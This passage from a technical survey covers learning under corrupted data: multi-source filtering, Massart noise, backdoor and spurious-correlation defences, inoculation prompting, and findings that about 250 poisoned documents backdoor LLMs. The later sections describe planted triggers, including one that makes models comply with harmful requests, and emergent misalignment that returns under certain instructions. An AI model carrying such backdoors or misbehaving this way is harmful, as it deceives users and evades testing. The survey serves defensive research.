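Many organisations combine data from several sources, such as the hospitals in a chain. In *FLEA* (2021), Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert show that fair learning becomes possible if the developer keeps the sources separate and more than half of them are uncorrupted, even if the adversary changes all the data in the others.

Iofinova and colleagues compare every pair of sources in three ways:

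- **Discrepancy** is the largest difference between the two sources in the error of any candidate rule.
- **Disparity** is the largest difference in the fairness gap of any candidate rule.
- **Disbalance** is the difference in the protected group's share of the records.

Adding the three numbers gives a distance between two sources. Suppose three of five sources are clean. Each clean source is close to at least three sources, counting itself. A harmful source is far from all three clean ones, so it can be close to at most two, itself and the other corrupted source. The algorithm finds each source's third-smallest distance, again counting itself, keeps the three sources for which this is lowest, and trains any fair learner on their combined records. A corrupted source may pass the filter if it is close to the clean ones, but then it can do little harm.

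When the honest sources come from the same distribution, the error and parity gap measured on the selected records approach their true values as each source grows. No algorithm could guarantee this if it received the records already merged. The researchers tested the method on four standard datasets, which they split into 3 to 11 sources, and on census data from 51 US regions, with an adversary controlling up to 25 of them. They tried ten kinds of manipulation, as well as unaltered data, and report that the filter protected fair learners even where earlier robust methods failed.

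Honest sources often differ, and the theorem holds only when the differences are small. Each honest source's total variation distance from the target must be less than one eighteenth of the smaller group's share. For a 10% minority, the limit is 0.6%, but the two invented hospitals are 45% apart. The method can still work outside this limit, but without the guarantee. The method also cannot detect a bias that most sources share. If police in most regions arrest one group more often for the same crime, the filter will keep the data from those regions and may discard the data from the others.

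### Noise that cannot concentrate

The adversary in the bank example succeeds by concentrating its corruption. Only 1% of the records are false, but they make up half of the records for applications C and D. Recovery is possible under a noise model that excludes such concentration.

Under Massart noise, each label flips independently with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds a limit η below 1/2. The inputs and group memberships stay correct. This is roughly equivalent to letting an adversary choose the labels of a random fraction η of the examples, as when a few prejudiced annotators receive a random share of the work. The correct label is still more common for every input, so two populations with different correct labels cannot produce identical records.

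If some candidate rule is perfect, ERM can find it despite such an adversary. Diochnos gives a proof, credited to Sloan, that ERM needs no more examples than suffice for purely random flips at the same rate. Any label the adversary chooses to leave alone only makes the perfect rule fit better.

The hospital example shows why both conditions matter. The contributor relabelled 53% of the marked scans from sick minority patients, which exceeds the Massart limit. If the contributor had relabelled only 76 of these 190 scans (40%), the noise would have stayed within the limit, but ERM would still have switched to the split mark rule because none of the four candidate rules is perfect.

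ERM can also take too long to compute. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The algorithm resembles DRO in that one player chooses a classifier and the other searches for a part of the data where that classifier does badly. Under Massart noise, this search cannot make the learner reject the correct classifier, because most labels in every part of the data are correct and so that classifier does well throughout. Emphasising high-loss regions is therefore safer here than in data that an attacker has poisoned freely.

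The guarantee only limits the algorithm's error to slightly above η, even if most inputs have far less noise. If labels flip 40% of the time in one small group and almost never elsewhere, the best classifier might disagree with 5% of the recorded labels, while the guarantee allows 40%. Chen and colleagues show that a broad class of algorithms, including every known method for this problem, would need an impractically large number of steps to match the best classifier. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) continues this work for data with no examples close to the boundary, and extends it to models in which even the clean labels are partly random.

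Chen and colleagues also tested their algorithm on the Adult Income dataset with noise rates that differed between demographic groups. Such differences can arise when some groups trust a lender less and report their finances less accurately. Adding noise to the labels of people outside a minority group sometimes made standard algorithms much worse for people inside it. Their algorithm had competitive overall accuracy and avoided this harm, although it had no fairness constraint and its design did not use group membership.

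## Whether one defence works for all three problems in neural networks

Liu and colleagues conclude from the formal match between backdoors and spurious correlations that researchers can adapt methods for either problem to the other. Tests on trained networks support part of this claim, but they do not separate three findings: networks may learn planted and accidental features in the same way (a shared mechanism), one procedure may reduce the harm from both (a shared defence), and one theorem may prove a limit on that harm (a shared guarantee). A shared mechanism can even hinder a shared defence, because a procedure that searches for neglected patients may find planted records instead.

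### A spurious correlation made on purpose

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". By this definition, "contains the trigger" is also a feature, and a backdoor is a planted feature that predicts the attacker's label.

In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a photograph of something else contained a hat. Every altered photograph still showed a cat and had the label "cat", so a person checking the labels would have found no errors. In their other example, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", even though nobody tampered with its training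 data.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. They identify the assumptions behind earlier defences and when each one fails.

| Assumption | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The network represents poisoned and clean examples differently | The attacker knows the defence and makes the representations overlap |
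| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

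s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If a backdoor works, g is low when k is zero and high when k includes all the poisoned examples, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between.

To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and estimated how much each training image affects the prediction for every other image. They then searched for sets of images that strongly support one another, and usually discarded the 10% of images that turned up most often. Across eight attacks, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71% against one of the others.

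The search finds strong features whether or not anyone planted them. At the invented hospital, the strongest feature could well be the mark, which appears on 2,300 of the unaltered records. The mechanism is the same as in a backdoor, but discarding those records would ruin the data. Although it would remove the spurious correlation, it would leave only 100 sick patients among the remaining 7,700.

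### Counting words

For text, He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, use a simpler test that does not require training a model. If a word appears in n examples, and a share p̂ of them have a certain label, they compare p̂ with the label's share p in the whole dataset:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose half of all film reviews are negative. A word that appears in 400 reviews, 55% of them negative, has a z-score of 2. If all 400 are negative, the score is 20. He and colleagues discard examples containing words or sentence structures whose scores are extreme outliers.

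BERT, a language model, was fine-tuned on each of four datasets after 20% of the training examples had been poisoned. For two of the datasets, the table gives the percentage of test examples containing the trigger that received the attacker's label. The last column gives the same percentage for a model trained on clean data.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | After filtering | Trained on clean data |
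|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare words | 100.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Film reviews, inserted sentence | 100.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews, sentence structure | 95.9 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| News, rare words | 99.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| News, inserted sentence | 99.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| News, sentence structure | 99.8 | 99.5 | 4.1 |

Filtering almost completely stopped the attacks that inserted words. In the last row, it removed about 93% of the poisoned examples, but the rest kept the backdoor working. Filtering also discarded between 3.5% and 38% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and attack. Overall accuracy barely changed, but one cannot tell from that average whether one group lost more examples than another.

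The test assumes that a single word should reveal little about the label, but in medical images a single genuine feature can be highly predictive. On the hospital's unaltered records, the mark has a z-score of about 75 for "sick" and a positive result from the even tissue rule has a z-score of about 70, so the statistic does not distinguish the spurious feature from the genuine one.

### Poisoned examples and neglected groups look alike

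In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets to confirm that Just Train Twice can strengthen a poisoning attack. They planted a backdoor in 1% of the training images and recorded which images the method selected for extra weight. They then repeated the training but kept the poisoned images out of the selection.

| Percentage | Waterbirds | CelebA |
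|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images selected | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| Smallest group selected | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Large groups selected | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Attack success, standard method | 20.4 | 97.7 |
| Attack success, poisoned images kept out | 0.5 | 0.3 |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 79% either way, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the backdoor. A method that looks for small clusters of images had the same weakness on Waterbirds.

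EPIc, a defence against poisoning, removes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. It stopped the backdoors, but it also removed most of the smallest group. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIc and 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing minority images. On the full dataset the difference was only 2.3 points, well within the variation between runs, so the size of the harm is less certain than its direction.

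Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then combined the two methods, using EPIc to decide which images Just Train Twice should not emphasise. Reducing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. If EPIc had identified only the poisoned images, the combination could have given the same protection while keeping worst-group accuracy above 80%.

Methods that use the loss also have a proven limit. Suppose a first model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in the group it fits best. If an attacker relabels examples from that group, the model gives their false labels an average probability of only 5%. As long as the labels in every genuine group average more than 5%, the relabelled examples are the hardest to fit. A loss threshold low enough to select a neglected group will therefore tend to select the relabelled examples too.

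The result for averages extends to individual examples only if variation within groups is small. If a neglected group averages 40%, the theorem guarantees that a genuine example has the lower loss 90% of the time only if the standard deviation is at most 0.04 in both sets. The theorem also does not rule out methods such as DORO, which trim the very highest losses before reweighting the rest. But DORO's experiments tested noisy labels, not triggers planted by an attacker. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also concerns noise, and tests a single reweighting method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other benchmarks.

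### One repair for several faults

Mehta's transfer experiments left it unclear whether a remedy for one bias carries over to another. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, provide a more direct test by applying one repair to several kinds of fault:

- **Backdoors.** They blended a logo into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.1% for ImageNet, and changed the labels to the attacker's class.
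- **Spurious correlations.** They added a pattern to about half of the images in one class and left the labels correct.
- **Feature leakage.** They used images of handwritten digits with an empty block above or below the digit, which networks wrongly treat as informative.
- **Skin lesions.** Some photographs of benign lesions contain coloured patches, so a classifier can learn to associate the patches with "benign".

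The repair edits a trained network and needs at least one corrupted image together with a clean version of it. A layer of the network multiplies its input, the "key" k, by a matrix of weights W. The edit changes W so that the corrupted image's key, k*, produces the output that the clean image would have produced:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here Λ is a vector that the method solves for, and C summarises how keys vary together in the training data. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k. This number is close to zero when k is unrelated to k*, so the edit leaves most of the network's behaviour unchanged.

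The best layer to edit varies from case to case, so the method estimates how much each layer contributes to the difference between the predictions for the two images, and how much of that contribution an edit could change. It edits the highest-scoring layer, measures the remaining difference and repeats. It stops when the difference is small enough or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

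The next table compares the repair with ordinary fine-tuning of the last convolutional layer. For spurious patterns, the measure is the network's accuracy on images with the pattern minus its accuracy on images without it.

| Fault and measure | Before | Fine-tuning, 20 clean images | Repair, 1 clean image | Repair, 20 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10: attack success | 99.9% | 13.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
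| Backdoor, ImageNet: attack success | 87.2% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Spurious pattern, CIFAR-10: accuracy gap | 5.6 points | 10.7 points | 1.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Spurious pattern, ImageNet: accuracy gap | 10.4 points | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Empty block: leakage score | 3.60 | 2.93 | 2.42 | Not reported |

With 20 clean images, overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points in the backdoor and spurious-pattern tests. A repair based on one image with the trigger in the bottom right corner also kept attack success below 10% when the trigger was in the other positions tested.

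In the skin lesion test, the repair stopped the network from relying on the patches but did not make it better at recognising benign lesions. With ten clean images, the repair cut the accuracy gap between images with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on images with patches from 87.5% to 62.5%. Accuracy on images without patches stayed near 61%.

This is good evidence for a shared defence, but it has limits. The planted backdoors and spurious patterns were visually similar, and Yang and colleagues used only one type of backdoor attack. A developer also has to find the fault before making a clean version of an affected image. Removing the mark from a scan would be easy once someone had noticed it, but there is no obvious clean version of a patient from a group that the model serves badly. None of the tests measured errors across demographic groups,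 so the repair's effect on unwanted bias is unknown.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Language models can generalise too broadly from narrow training data. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This can happen without a planted trigger because the training data do not specify how the model should behave on other subjects.

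In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose adding an instruction to the training examples that requests the unwanted behaviour, then removing it when people use the model. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction said that the model always speaks Spanish, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

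The same method reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets. It also worked against a backdoor when the instruction mentioned that an unusual token triggers the bad behaviour, even though the instruction did not identify the token or the poisoned examples. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, extends the method to spurious correlations. The researchers trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was favourable and every other review was not, then reversed this correlation in the test data. Training with an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions that named a different feature,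 such as food, did much worse.

Together, the two papers cover backdoors, spurious correlations and unintended generalisation, so inoculation is the broadest shared defence of those tested here. But it requires the developer to describe the fault in words, and small changes of wording can matter. In an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, Wichers and colleagues found that replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made one instruction far less effective.

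Later work found a more serious weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation instruction still gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions, including one to be a direct, honest assistant. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes inoculation as the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but adds that restoring or paraphrasing the training instruction brings the misalignment back. In these cases the instruction acts much like a backdoor trigger. The misalignment appears only under certain instructions instead of generally, so an ordinary test may miss it.

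### Small numbers of poisoned documents

Many guarantees against poisoning depend on ε, the fraction of corrupted examples. For language models, that fraction can be a poor measure of the danger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. The poisoning was designed to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

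About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the success of a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These were simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early would survive the safety training developers normally do before release.

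The results are compatible with theorems in which the harm shrinks with ε, because those theorems usually limit average error on clean data. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so a backdoor can work whenever the phrase appears and still barely affect that average. A useful guarantee has to cover a test distribution in which the attacker adds the trigger. If every prompt contains the trigger, the total variation distance from clean text is close to 1, and a ball of that radius contains nearly every possible distribution. A Wasserstein ball could be much smaller if its metric treats inserting a short phrase as a small change, but the simple norm penalty that protects a linear model over such a ball does not apply to a neural network.

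Khaddaj and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, that their search identifies exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and the estimates of each image's influence are accurate enough. An exact search would take too long on a real dataset, so their experiments used an approximate one that the theorem does not cover. Even an exact search would not guarantee any limit on the errors for a small group, and if that group had the strongest feature, the search would remove its records instead of the poisoned ones.
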